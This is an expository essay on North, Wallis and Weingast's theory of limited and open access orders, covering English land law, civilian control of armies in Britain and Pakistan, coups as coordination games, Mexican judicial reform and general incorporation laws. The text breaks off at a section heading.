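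That correction is crucial because governments rarely go to the IMF when things are going well. Good Authority's *Do IMF Reforms Make Civil Wars More Likely?* (2010) points out that it is hard to tell whether the crisis or the programme does the harm. An invented example shows how a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 country-years include 200 crisis years with a 4 percent risk of civil war and 800 calm years with a 1 percent risk. If the IMF had programmes in 160 of the crisis years and 80 of the calm ones, and they had no effect on war, war would still break out in 3 percent of the programme years and about 1.2 percent of the others. Researchers can adjust for this only by making assumptions about why countries sign up, and unmeasured political trouble could cause both the signing and the war.

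Midtgaard, Vadlamannati and Soysa (2014), in *Does the IMF cause civil war?*, challenged both the theory and the evidence. They read Hartzell and colleagues as claiming that liberalisation hurts people badly enough that they start a civil war. In the 2007 paper, by contrast, the danger comes from armed elites who lose their privileges. Even a firm link between IMF programmes and war would not show whether lost rents or general hardship had caused it. A better test would record who lost what in each programme and whether the losers had armed followers. IMF loans may also reduce the risk of war by giving a government money to keep its coalition together.

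Sudan raises the same difficulty. Omar al-Bashir's government lost most of its oil income when South Sudan seceded in 2011. It cut bread subsidies in 2018, the price of a loaf tripled in some places, and protests spread across the country. The army removed Bashir in April 2019, and four years later it went to war with a paramilitary organisation, the Rapid Support Forces. The townspeople who lost cheap bread did not fight that war. The cut may have mattered because mass protest made Bashir a liability to his generals, but for years he had been short of money to pay them.

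### Does the argument excuse corruption?

The theory gives incumbents a respectable reason to refuse reform. A minister who owns the only cement works in the country could claim that his monopoly prevents civil war, and outsiders can seldom check the claim without risking one. Gray (2016), in *Access orders and the 'new' new institutional economics of development*, makes a deeper objection, arguing that the theory strips development of its progressive potential because it ignores how controlling violence may affect people's capabilities, rights and freedom. For example, a regime might keep its commanders from fighting each other by letting each treat the peasants in his district as he likes. Under the theory, this would count as a success in controlling violence, even though the peasants would presumably still be abused.

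North and colleagues reply that they are explaining why elites behave as they do, and that calling them corrupt does not explain it. North, Wallis and Weingast also write that for much of the world the alternative to limited access is "a descent into the hell of disorder" rather than an open access order like France, in a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *Iraq's Natural State*. The 2007 paper acknowledges that many of the reforms it favours would directly benefit elites and might even help them solidify their rents. North and colleagues argue that the poor gain too, because more mature limited access orders are richer and go through fewer of the crises that hurt everyone.

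The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that abolishing a corrupt system automatically produces a clean one. It does not answer Gray, because a peace can be better than war and still be much worse for ordinary people than another peace the same elites would have accepted. In the numerical example, A and B will keep the peace under a wide range of divisions, and the theory does not imply that they need every privilege they have.

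The Enough Project thinks that outsiders misjudged Congo by treating it as a failed state in need of aid and peacekeepers, when it was a kleptocracy run for its rulers' profit. Both descriptions could be partly true, and an anti-corruption campaign would do well to distinguish between the people it targets. Freezing the foreign bank accounts of officials who command no troops carries little risk of war, but closing the roadblocks where unpaid soldiers make their living is considerably riskier unless someone starts paying the soldiers first.

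## How elite privileges become legal rights

Elites want their privileges to be secure, but their coalition may need to give those privileges to new rivals, so it is not obvious why elites would turn them into legal rights.

North and colleagues ask when elites would exchange their separate privileges for a right that all of them hold on the same terms. Elites compete with each other and sometimes go to war, and the biggest threat to a duke's privileges usually comes from other dukes. A duke who makes this exchange gives up special treatment, but he also gains protection from rivals who might get special treatment at his expense. Many theories of political reform instead ask why elites give power away. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson divide society into an elite and the citizens and argue, roughly, that an elite shares power when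 it expects to lose it anyway and would lose less by conceding than through a revolution. North and colleagues object that elites are seldom united enough to decide anything together.

In this approach, each change had to suit members of the coalition at the time, for their own reasons. Elites did not need to foresee the result, and nobody in eighteenth-century Europe could have set out to build an open access order because nobody had seen one.

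North and colleagues name three "doorstep conditions" that allow elites to deal with each other impersonally on a large scale. They are rule of law for elites, public and private organisations that outlive their members, and consolidated political control of the military. A society that meets all three can move to open access, but it may also stay where it is or regress.

Rule of law for elites means that courts apply the law without bias among people of the same legal standing. The law itself can be unfair. Courts meet this condition if they give every free landholder the same hearing, even if they refuse to hear peasants at all. They may also meet it only in part, for example by treating elites alike in disputes over land but not over taxes or trade.

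### English land law

North and colleagues' main example is English land law, which they discuss in *The Natural State Applied*, a chapter of their book. After the Norman Conquest of 1066, William I shared out the country among his followers, and by 1086 about 1,500 men held land directly from him in return for military service and personal loyalty. When one of them died, his land went back to the king, who needed a capable commander and could not assume that the dead man's son would be one.

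Landholders soon wanted to pass their estates to their children. Henry I promised in 1100 that heirs could take up their inheritance for a just payment, and by the end of the twelfth century most heirs of free landholders gained title as soon as the landholder died. But the king could still hold the estates of his direct tenants until their heirs had paid him. If an heir was a child, the lord could run the estate until the child came of age, a right called wardship.

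Free landholders could defend their land in the king's courts. A man who had been forced off his land could quickly have a jury of twelve neighbours decide whether this was unjust, and if they said it was, the court returned the land to him. Unfree tenants could go only to the court of the lord whose land they farmed.

The rules were clear, but powerful men had an advantage in using them. A lord with a weak claim to a neighbour's manor could take possession of it with armed followers, wait for the neighbour to sue, and then bribe or frighten the jurors. Weak claims were easy to find, because a statute of 1285 let owners attach conditions to gifts of land, such as its return to the giver's family if a marriage produced no son. After generations of such gifts among families that often intermarried, many great estates had several possible owners. Parliament legislated against these abuses from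 the late fourteenth century, with little effect for two hundred years.

North and colleagues think this uncertainty was useful to the coalition. Estates could pass to lords who were gaining strength, often through the courts and without open war. This did not always prevent fighting, and they describe the Wars of the Roses in the later fifteenth century as the largest of the land wars.

The law became more uniform as judges, landowners and kings pursued their own interests. From the late fifteenth century, royal courts began to protect copyholders, tenants whose title rested on a copy of an entry in the manor court's records. The judges probably wanted business that was going to Chancery, a rival royal court. Payments were due when the legal holder of land died, so landowners avoided them by transferring title to trustees, who held the land for the owner during his life and then for his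 heir. Henry VIII and Parliament tried to stop this in 1536, but lawyers found a gap in the statute. In 1540 the king let landowners leave most of their land by will, which made it much clearer who would inherit. By the early seventeenth century, the major lords had stopped using the courts to seize land.

The crown still had its right of wardship over its direct tenants. It sold wardships to its friends, who often resold them to the child's mother, and it received only about a quarter of what the final buyers paid. Lord Burghley, who ran the Court of Wards under Elizabeth I, used these sales to reward royal servants. His son cut out the middlemen and raised more money for the crown, but the court lost its support in Parliament. The Tenures Abolition Act of 1660 abolished the court, gave the king other revenue in return and turned all military tenures into a single tenure without feudal dues.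 From then on, North and colleagues say, England had rule of law for elite land.

The reform did not spread land ownership more widely. In 1436 the 234 largest landowners held about a fifth of England, and ownership was still highly concentrated two centuries later. The reform also came when land mattered less to the balance of power, because kings had long raised armies with money instead of grants of land, and trade had created other sources of wealth. The coalition may have been willing to make land secure partly because it no longer needed to move estates around to keep the peace. If so, England is weaker evidence about assets that a coalition still needs to reallocate to keep the peace.

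### Why identical rights are easier to defend

North and colleagues argue that once all elites hold the same right, they have a common interest in protecting it. A court that weakens one lord's right of inheritance sets a precedent against every other lord, whereas a ruling against a privilege that only one lord holds threatens nobody else.

Suppose ten lords each have an estate worth 100, and the king seizes one. If each lord holds his estate by a separate charter, the other nine can ignore the seizure. But if all ten hold their estates by the same rule, the seizure weakens the rule for everyone. If it raises each of the other nine lords' risk of losing his estate by 5 percentage points, their expected losses rise by 5 each, or 45 in total. They therefore have a reason to help the victim even if they dislike him.

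The king could still divide the lords by sharing the seized estate among the nine. Each would get about 11, which is more than the 5 he expects to lose. A lord would do better to refuse only if he thought the seizure raised his own chance of loss by more than 11 percentage points. Each lord may also hope that the others will resist without him. Equal rights therefore give owners a reason to act together but do not guarantee that the owners will do so.

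The removal of James II in 1688 fits the argument fairly well. His brother, Charles II, had kept the support of one elite faction, the Tories, against another, the Whigs. James alienated the Tories too, and the two factions joined to replace him. They then agreed that no king could override laws made by Parliament. Many of them also objected to having a Catholic king, so defending common rights was not their only motive.

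### Organisations that outlive their members

A perpetually lived organisation continues to exist when its members change. A partnership does not qualify, because when one partner dies or leaves, the others must form a new one. A corporation can qualify, because no single member can dissolve it at will and the law treats it as a person with its own rights and duties. But a company that exists only as long as the king wants it to is not perpetually lived, however old it is.

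Such organisations let elites make much longer-term promises. A contract with an insurance company may pay out after everyone who signed it has died, so the customer has to believe that people not yet born will honour it and that a future government will make them. A government whose commitments end with the current ruler or coalition cannot offer that assurance.

Roman law recognised cities and associations as legal persons, but the emperor was the source of the law and could change it. He could dissolve any organisation, though he might lose support by doing so, and he could not bind himself or his successors never to do it. Roman lawyers also never settled whether a city was liable for its mayor's decisions.

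Many European kings later claimed the same freedom. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries they argued that their powers came from God, so no king could give those powers away or bind his successor. This made their promises worth less, because a new king could take back land that an earlier one had sold.

A competing doctrine held that rulers could sell or give away common property only with consent. Thirteenth-century popes, bishops and kings swore to follow this rule for the property of the church, the diocese or the kingdom. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz described the related idea that a king had two bodies, one mortal and the other an office that never died. If the king sold land with the consent of the kingdom's representatives, the sale bound the office, and therefore the next king.

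The Duchy of Lancaster shows the difference between property a king owns personally and property he holds through his office. When Henry IV became king in 1399, he arranged with Parliament to keep the duchy's lands as his private property, separate from the crown. Edward IV, from the rival house of York, later seized the throne and tried to treat the duchy as his own. Parliament instead made it a corporation that the king controlled only through his office.

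The body that gives consent must also last and be able to meet against the ruler's wishes. The Council of Constance, which opened in 1414, gave church councils ultimate authority over the pope and expected them to meet regularly, but by mid-century popes had stopped calling councils. North and colleagues conclude that a state needs at least two lasting organisations that can hold each other to their commitments. This is Wallis's point about two armed men who guard each other, applied to institutions.

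In England, Parliament became the second organisation. After 1688 the king could no longer change the terms of the government's debt without a new act of Parliament, and the debt rose from about 5 percent of national income to 40 percent in less than ten years. War with France gave the government a strong reason to borrow, but lenders also had to trust it with far more money than the earlier Stuart kings could raise.

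In the early United States, the money in a state treasury legally belonged to the treasurer. When he died or left office, the state had to audit his accounts, and if they did not balance, it could spend years in court trying to recover the difference. Even a small office such as the treasury became a lasting organisation only when its accounts no longer belonged to the treasurer.

### How the conditions support one another

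A corporation needs courts that enforce its contracts and protect it from its members' enemies, so rule of law for elites helps organisations last. Lasting organisations support the rule of law in turn, because a town or a bank can defend its legal position for longer than any one person could. Consolidated control of the military protects both the rule of law and these organisations, because private armies make contracts between followers of different lords unsafe. Lasting organisations that control money can also restrain the army by deciding how much to spend on it.

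North and colleagues think the conditions built on one another in this way in Britain, France, the Dutch Republic and the United States, but they do not think every society must follow the same order. A society that meets the conditions also need not go further. Elites with secure rights may be content to keep everyone else out, and a faction that becomes strong enough may break the rules.

Copying another country's legal code or company law does not create the conditions either, for the same reason that many reforms urged by donors change little.

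### Mexican banks and the courts

Mexico was the book's example of lasting organisations without secure law. Its banks were corporations, but the state had nationalised them in 1982 and could threaten to do so again. Even banks owned by powerful people could not get the courts to enforce property rights in land clearly enough to support mortgage lending. Diaz-Cayeros, by contrast, judged that Mexico already had rule of law for elites. Such disagreement among specialists about a well-studied country suggests that the condition is hard to apply precisely.

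Since then, Mexico has switched to electing all its judges, under a constitutional amendment of 2024. The first election, in June 2025, had a low turnout. According to Mondaq's *Changes To Mexican Judicial Reform Highlight The Importance Of Proactive Investment Treaty*, an amendment in 2026 moved the next election to June 2028 and introduced professional examinations for candidates, after critics questioned the qualifications of the judges elected in 2025.

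Mexico's government has also restricted the *amparo*, the lawsuit people use to challenge official acts that violate their rights. Courts can suspend an act while they hear the case, but *Outlook 2026* (Ostos Fulda, 2026) reports new limits on these suspensions in cases that may affect the public interest or the financial system. An association of federal judges complains that the changes also make it easier for officials to disobey *amparo* rulings, according to Noroeste's *Jufed lleva a CoIDH reformas judiciales y Coparmex alerta por impacto*. In TV Azteca's *Ha desincentivando la inversión* (2026), Javier Laynez, a retired Supreme Court justice, says that the government's financial intelligence unit can now freeze accounts without a court order.

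Mexico's banks have adapted to the judicial reform instead of fighting it. Emilio Romano, president of the Mexican Banking Association, says in Vanguardia's *Propone ABM ajustes para dar certeza a la reforma judicial* that banks will not judge whether the reform is good or bad but want impartial and prompt rulings. He also says many large banks no longer want to act as trustees because the rules on trusts are unclear. The association wants more courts that specialise in commercial cases. Only two courts specialise in financial cases, and banks can wait up to two years to collect collateral, according to Nolasco (2026), in *Banqueros piden a SCJN acelerar juzgados financieros para el cobro de garantías*. Tapia (2026), in *El temor por la reforma judicial pasa factura*, describes a survey by the employers' confederation Coparmex in which nearly three in ten firms were holding back investment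 because of the reform. About 81 percent were strengthening their legal protection or considering changes.

Much of this evidence comes from business groups and judges with an interest in the outcome. Slow courts are not necessarily biased, since a two-year wait may affect every creditor alike. Elected judges might treat borrowers more fairly than their predecessors did. The restrictions on suspending official acts matter more for the theory, because a bank facing nationalisation or a frozen account would need a court that could stop the government in time.

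Wallis (2008), in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, argues that organisations constrain the rules in limited access orders, whereas the rules constrain organisations in open access orders. Mexico seems to fit the limited access pattern, since its governing party, Morena, promoted the changes to the courts that are supposed to restrain its government. But a party in an open access order can also amend a constitution if it wins enough seats. A clearer test would be whether the elected judges rule against Morena's government when it has a lot to lose, and whether the government obeys them.

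### Are the conditions necessary or sufficient?

North and colleagues call the doorstep conditions "necessary, but not sufficient" for a transition to open access. They say that classical Athens, Republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy appear to have reached the doorstep without making the transition. Rome is an awkward example because, by North and colleagues' own account, the Romans never worked out how to create perpetually lived organisations, which are one of the conditions. Even without Rome, it is plausible that the conditions are not sufficient, since elites can gain a great deal from secure rights without extending them to anyone else.

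The claim that these conditions are necessary is harder to assess. It rests mainly on the few countries whose history North and colleagues used to develop the theory, and because each condition is a matter of degree, almost any successful country could be said to have met it well enough. France went through about eighty years of republics and monarchies after 1800 and still opened access, so a state can apparently be lasting enough for the theory even if its constitution keeps changing. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012) tried to measure the conditions and test them statistically in *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*. Without an agreed threshold for each condition, it is safer to say that the conditions make open access more likely than to say that no country can achieve it without them.

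## Bringing armed force under civilian control

North and colleagues think consolidated political control of the military is the hardest doorstep condition to meet. In most limited access orders, the armed members of the dominant coalition keep one another in check. Consolidation puts all of a country's soldiers, ships and weapons under one organisation, such as a defence ministry. Private wars become rare, but if that organisation abuses its power, nobody else has the force to stop it. In *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, Kohn (1997) counts this among the oldest problems of government, because armies have been able to overturn or subvert governments since ancient times.

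A faction that takes over all the armed forces has also consolidated control of them, but North and colleagues expect the result to be a tyranny. They expect it to be brief, because elites without soldiers have no reason to believe the faction's promises. However, they name the Soviet Union as a limited access order that had consolidated control, and it lasted about seventy years.

Elites will willingly give up their own soldiers only if they believe that together they can discipline the army without fighting it. North and colleagues admit that logic alone does not show how elites could do this. They look to the other doorstep conditions for the answer, since these can give a country laws that bind its leader and lasting organisations that control something the army needs.

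### Four tests of political control

A professional army is no proof of political control, since rulers have employed professional soldiers for thousands of years. Nor is a civilian president. North and colleagues propose four tests:

1. The government can win and keep office without the army's active support.
2. Serving officers do not sit as legislators or hold executive office.
3. The army does not own major economic assets that it can buy or sell without civilian consent.
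4. Civilians choose the top commanders.

They treat these tests as matters of degree and think that many countries, perhaps most, do not have political control of the military.

Pakistan has elections and a civilian prime minister, but its civilians have given up much of their power over commanders. Asim Munir became army chief in November 2022 for a three-year term. IANS's *Asim Munir's quiet takeover* (2026), which relays an opinion magazine's account, reports that parliament extended the term to five years in November 2024 and that he became a field marshal in May 2025. In November 2025 the 27th constitutional amendment created the post of Chief of Defence Forces, which the army chief also holds. Rickenstorf (2026) reports in *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan’s New Defence Laws* that five-star officers now have immunity for life and that parliament needs a two-thirds vote to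 remove one. The National Assembly can remove a prime minister by a simple majority, so Munir is harder to dismiss than the prime minister.

The National Assembly passed the Defence Forces of Pakistan Act on 20 August 2026 while the opposition walked out. According to Outlook India's *Asim Munir’s Expanding Power In Pakistan*, the draft lets the Chief of Defence Forces retire, discharge or retain anyone in the armed forces except people appointed under Article 243 of the constitution, which covers the service chiefs. Civilians keep some authority, since the draft makes him "responsible" to the federal government for matters of command, and the prime minister chairs the body that controls nuclear weapons.

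Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, sits in neither parliament nor the cabinet. But in April 2025 the government also made the serving head of the Inter-Services Intelligence agency, a lieutenant general, national security adviser, which appears to conflict with the rule against officers holding executive office. Foundations for soldiers and veterans, such as the Fauji Foundation, own fertiliser, cement and food companies. The foundations are legally separate from the army, so whether the army in effect owns these companies depends on whether ministers could block a sale that the generals wanted.

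The hardest question to answer is whether Pakistan's government needs the army to stay in office, because the two currently agree and outsiders would find out only if they fell out. History suggests that it does, since three generals, Ayub Khan, Zia-ul-Haq and Pervez Musharraf, have headed military regimes there. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, describes the recent changes as one of the most sweeping expansions of military power in the country's recent history, although an elected government oversaw them. A legislature can thus follow every constitutional procedure and still end up with less control over its army.

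### Who decides when to fight

North and colleagues think that political control of the military depends on officers deciding only how to fight, while a body that represents elites without soldiers decides when to fight and how much to spend. An army needs pay, food and ammunition every year, so whoever can withhold them has some power over it, even without weapons.

Military officers could seize the treasury, but they would soon spend it and then need people to keep paying taxes and lending money. Merchants and bankers can hide their wealth or refuse to lend. A civilian body therefore has real power over the officers only if its members control wealth that soldiers cannot easily take and use. No such body can exist independently where the leading men each combine military command, land and office, as they did in medieval England.

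Large armies do not by themselves lead to a separation between military and economic organisations. Spain had an enormous army and navy in the sixteenth century, but it financed them through personal connections at court. Russian rulers lacked the money to pay for a loyal army, so they gave soldiers land instead. Neither country developed separate economic organisations strong enough to restrain its military.

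### How Parliament paid for the army and navy

In the fourteenth century, fewer than one in ten ships in the English navy belonged to the king. Towns supplied the rest, along with officers and crews. In the 1630s Charles I demanded money from the towns instead of ships, and the argument over whether king or Parliament should control that money was a central cause of the Civil War of 1642.

The settlement that followed the removal of James II gave Parliament much more control over the army and the king's income. The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act, which let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion, expired after a short period, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. Since the reign of Henry IV, kings had received the income from customs duties for life. William III wanted the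 same, but Parliament granted it to him for only four years.

William also fought a war with France from 1689 to 1697. During the war, England had an average of more than 115,000 men in arms and spent almost £5.5 million a year on them, about 74 percent of the state's budget. William needed Parliament to vote the money, and Parliament has met every year since 1689.

The navy's suppliers came to depend less on personal connections. In 1665 the navy owed about £426,000 to Denis Gauden, who bought its food on credit he arranged personally, then waited for the government to repay him. After the war, nobody could suggest a better system than renewing his contract and adding partners in case he died. Other merchants were reluctant to compete because they could not know whose debts the navy would pay first. The navy's administration was still poor in 1693, when it failed to protect a convoy bound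 for the Mediterranean. The French captured 92 merchant ships and sold them for 30 million livres, more than their own navy's budget the previous year.

The navy then began to pay its suppliers with navy bills, promises of payment that it honoured in a fixed order. A supplier could sell his bill to an investor at a discount for immediate cash, so he no longer needed friends in the navy to get paid. The navy could now invite several large firms to compete, and its food became better and cheaper. In 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month, but during the Seven Years' War Admiral Hawke stayed off the French coast for six months.

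Investors also gained a way to discipline the navy, since they would charge it higher interest if it paid late. This is a good example of control by non-military means, but it applies to spending and does not explain why an admiral would obey an order he disliked. North and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know who the suppliers were or how they were connected to the government, so some personal favours may have survived the reform.

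### Did 1689 change the rules or the balance of power?

Historians disagree about why Parliament became so powerful. In their 1989 article *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution changed the rules that bound the king. Parliament gained a permanent role and the right to audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. In their view, the king kept to these rules because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove him, as it had removed James II.

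Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that the revolution was a turning point but argue that it changed the balance of power and created very few new rules. The Declaration of Rights said only that Parliament should meet frequently, and a statute from the reign of Edward III had already called for yearly meetings. In 1641 Parliament had abolished the special courts that kings used to enforce their proclamations, and it had set up a committee in 1644 and a commission in 1667 to examine the government's accounts. Kings also knew before 1688 that they could lose their thrones, since Charles I had been executed.

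In their account, trade had made merchants and manufacturers richer, and many of them supported the Whigs. The Whigs wanted a large and costly war against France on land as well as at sea, and a state that would pay for it and support manufacturing. The Tories wanted a cheaper war, fought mainly at sea. William mostly sympathized with the Tories, but only the Whigs were willing to provide the money he needed to fight France. The Whigs dominated Parliament in the following decades, and policy came to reflect their interests.

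A simpler explanation is that war made William depend on Parliament. Pincus and Robinson reply that he caused his own shortage of money, partly by giving up the hearth tax, which had earned James II £200,000 a year. But that sum would have covered less than 4 percent of military spending, so William would have needed Parliament even with the tax. Their stronger reply is that Louis XIV fought the same war without giving up much authority.

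Pincus and Robinson seem right about most of the settlement. Even the ban on a peacetime army without Parliament's consent was presented as existing law. The Mutiny Act is better evidence for North and Weingast because it was new and gave Parliament a regular opportunity to withdraw the army's legal powers of discipline. If the balance of power mattered more than the rules, however, a country that copied the British rules without a strong commercial party in its legislature would probably gain little control over its army.

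Pincus and Robinson say that much more research is needed on what made the new arrangement enforce itself. It is especially puzzling that the officers kept obeying, since they commanded more than 100,000 men and could presumably have marched on Parliament.

### Why promises to soldiers are hard to believe

A government that builds an army strong enough to defend it also makes a coup easier. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) analyse how a government aware of this danger might decide how strong to make its army.

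Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, model a rich elite that fears democracy because poorer citizens would vote for public goods at its expense. The elite can allow democracy or build an army to prevent it. If it builds an army, it must either pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal or risk a coup. The elite tends to allow democracy when inequality is low, because it then has less to lose from democracy, or when the army would be ineffective, because it has less to gain from repression.

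If democracy does come, the new government inherits the army. It will want to shrink the army and cut soldiers' pay as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so although the government can pay them well today, they will not believe its promises about later years.

Suppose a coup has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, a soldier earns 4 a year for ten years, and if it fails, he gets nothing, so his expected pay from a coup is 20. A government that could commit to ten years of pay would need to offer only slightly more than 2 a year. But suppose he expects reform after two years, followed by eight years at 1 a year. The government would then have to pay him more than 6 a year until the reform, and if it could afford only 5, it could not prevent the coup.

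A foreign threat can make the promise believable because the government will need its soldiers for longer. If the soldier expects reform only after six years, he will stay loyal for pay of about 2.7 a year. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that democracy is more likely to last when the army matters more for national defence. Pakistan fits this result poorly, since its long rivalry with India has not prevented repeated military rule. A foreign threat might also make the army larger and better able to take power.

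Income from natural resources has the opposite effect on democracies in the model, because soldiers who seize power also seize that income. Costa Rica removed the problem by disbanding its army in 1949, and its democracy lasted while Guatemala and El Salvador had repressive military dictatorships. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of abolishing the army, because the countries also differed in other ways, and a country with dangerous neighbours could hardly disband its army.

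### Coups depend on what soldiers expect of one another

Soldiers who would all gain from a coup still need to be confident that enough others will join. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is best understood as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what he thinks the others will do. Neither the strength of each side nor public support normally decides the result.

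Suppose an officer gains 1 if he joins a successful coup and loses 4 if he joins one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses 3 when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. He should then join whenever he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed, even if he likes the government. If every officer reasons this way, a rumour that raises their estimate of the coup's chances from 40 to 60 percent could bring down a government.

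Coup plotters often seize the main radio station first to persuade other officers that almost everyone supports them and that any resistance is minor, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Australian Outlook reports that coups by high-ranking officers are much more likely to succeed. That fits this explanation, because a general can make his success look inevitable more easily than a sergeant can.

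Singh's finding helps explain how unarmed politicians can control an army. An officer who expects his colleagues to obey the elected government has good reason to obey it, and a clear rule about who appoints commanders helps every officer predict whom the others will follow. Such expectations can last for centuries or change quickly. The finding also suggests a drawback to consolidating command. Munir commands all three services and can end most officers' careers, so an officer who doubted him would struggle to believe that others would resist. Splitting the forces makes coordination harder, but the forces may then fight each other, as Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces have done. A commander who wants to seize power must also persuade many people to go along with him, unless machines can replace them.

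Singh counted about nine coup attempts a year worldwide in the period he studied. They took place in 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon and Myanmar. They also took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025.

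### What control does for an owner without soldiers

If all soldiers answer to one political authority, a miller no longer needs a lord with a private army as his patron, because a neighbouring lord cannot send armed men to take the mill. The miller can also sell flour to strangers without asking which lord they follow. His taxes help pay for the army, and if he has a vote, he also has a small say in its size.

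The state becomes the main threat to the miller's property. If a general or a president uses the army for his own purposes, the miller has no other lord to protect him. He has to rely on the people who approve the army's budget, lend it money or serve in it, and on citizens' willingness to resist abuse.

Evidence from England suggests that political control of the army may make little difference to ordinary owners in ordinary years. Pincus and Robinson largely agree with scholars who think that property was already secure before 1688, and they quote the Earl of Nottingham, who thought that James II had infringed it as little as any king since the Norman Conquest. The growth of government debt after 1688 suggests that people who lent to the government gained more than ordinary owners did. But Pincus and Robinson also think that property might have become much less secure if James had succeeded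 in building an absolutist state. Control of the army may therefore mainly protect ordinary owners from a rare disaster, and they could hold their property peacefully for years without knowing whether they had that protection.

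## General incorporation laws and the opening of access

A country can meet all three doorstep conditions and still reserve its most useful organisations for a few people. In 1790, British or American business partners could form a partnership without permission, but each partner was liable for all the firm's debts. A corporation could own property, sue in its own name and outlive its founders, but to create one they normally needed a special charter, which the legislature or the crown granted to that one company.

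If the miller and some neighbours want to build a toll bridge, they need legislators to sponsor a bill granting them a charter, and the owner of the local ferry can ask other legislators to vote against it. If the bill passes, the charter may also forbid anyone else to build a bridge nearby. The Charles River Bridge Company in Massachusetts claimed such a monopoly but lost its case in the US Supreme Court. Even a charter without a monopoly created a rent, because competitors who could not incorporate were at a disadvantage.

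Under a general incorporation law, the legislature sets the conditions for forming a corporation, and an official registers any group that meets them. Applicants file a form and pay a fee, and there is nobody to lobby over an individual application. North and colleagues regard this as the economic side of the move to open access, and the growth of competitive parties as the political side.

### Charters as a political weapon

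In the eighteenth century, many politicians and writers in Britain and America thought corporations and parties threatened liberty. Under Robert Walpole, who led the British government from 1721 to 1742, companies such as the Bank of England depended on the government for their privileges, and many of their shareholders sat in Parliament. Walpole's critics feared he could use these privileges to buy a majority and escape Parliament's control. In 1791 James Madison opposed a charter for an American national bank partly because corporations had been "powerful machines" in European politics.

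Wallis (2006), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, distinguishes this fear from the modern idea of corruption. In what he calls venal corruption, private interests buy political favours, as when a railway bribes a legislator. In systematic corruption, politicians restrict entry to a business and give the resulting rents to people who then help them stay in power. A party that grants railway charters only to its supporters is corrupt in this sense even if no money changes hands. Limited access orders are held together in much the same way, so Wallis is in effect saying that eighteenth-century writers understood them well and wanted something better.

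In 1821 a New York faction led by Martin Van Buren, who later became president, changed the state constitution so that a bank charter needed the votes of two thirds of the legislature. Only Van Buren's faction could assemble that many votes, so the rule let it give charters to its friends, who gladly paid for its election campaigns.

William Leggett, a New York newspaper columnist, argued in the 1830s that the state should offer the advantages of incorporation to any group that wanted them. In 1838 New York adopted "free banking", which let any group that met the legal conditions open a bank. Because its opponents could now get bank charters too, a party could no longer use them to reward its supporters.

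New York had passed a narrower general law for manufacturers much earlier, in 1811. It covered listed products such as textiles, glass and iron, capped a company's capital at $100,000 and limited its life to twenty years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026) argues that legislatures used such early laws as industrial policy. That seems to explain the 1811 act better than a general objection to privilege does, since Americans had bought many of the listed goods from Britain and the two countries were close to war.

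### Debt and the new state constitutions

The broader change came after a financial disaster. *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption* (Wallis 2005) starts from the problem that a canal benefits only the places near it, while legislators from everywhere else have to vote for the taxes to pay for it.

Suppose a canal costs 1,000 and benefits three of a state's ten districts, and each district pays a tenth of the cost. The other seven would vote against it, since each would pay 100 and get nothing. Now suppose the state borrows the money and expects tolls to repay it. If the canal succeeds, the state also makes a profit of 200, which cuts each district's taxes by 20. If it fails, each district has to pay 100. A district far from the canal gains on average if the chance of success is better than five in six. At 90 percent it expects to gain 8 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100), but at 80 percent it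 expects to lose 4. If voters believe the chance is 90 percent when it is really 80, all ten districts may therefore vote for a canal on which the state should expect to lose money.

The states used what Wallis calls "taxless finance", along with land taxes that were heavier near the canals, to pay for canals, railways and banks. Indiana authorised $10 million in bonds when its annual budget was $50,000. A financial panic in 1839 stopped construction and lowered land prices. By 1841 the states owed $198 million, and by the summer of 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida were in default.

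Between 1842 and 1852 twelve states replaced their constitutions. Eleven of them restricted borrowing, usually by requiring the state to get voters' approval before taking on any large loan and to raise enough taxes to repay it. Wallis finds that the same eleven also required general incorporation laws, although the book he wrote with North and Weingast counts only eight.

He thinks the two reforms belonged together because a state that could no longer borrow freely could still sell privileges. New Jersey had given the Camden and Amboy railroad a monopoly on the route between New York and Philadelphia in return for a block of its shares. By the 1830s, Massachusetts got more than half of its income from a tax on bank capital. General incorporation laws took away most of what a state could charge for, since few people would pay much for a right that everyone had.

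Both parties contributed to the reforms. Five of the six states where Democrats and Whigs were about equally strong changed their constitutions in this way, compared with five of the eleven strongly Whig states and two of the eight strongly Democratic ones. In Indiana, delegates from both parties denounced the programme of 1836. Judge Kilgore drew laughter when he said he seemed to be the last survivor of the legislators who had voted for it.

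It is harder to show that fear of political machines was the reason for the incorporation clauses. Indiana's delegates accepted their state's clause so readily that the record contains no substantive debate. Better evidence comes from New York, where the lawyer E. P. Hurlbut wrote in 1845 that general laws would destroy the lobby and end the trading of votes. The state's new constitution required such laws a year later. Taxpayers who had just paid for failed canals may have cared more about their money than about the balance of the constitution, but both concerns led to the same reform.

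### Registration in Britain and France

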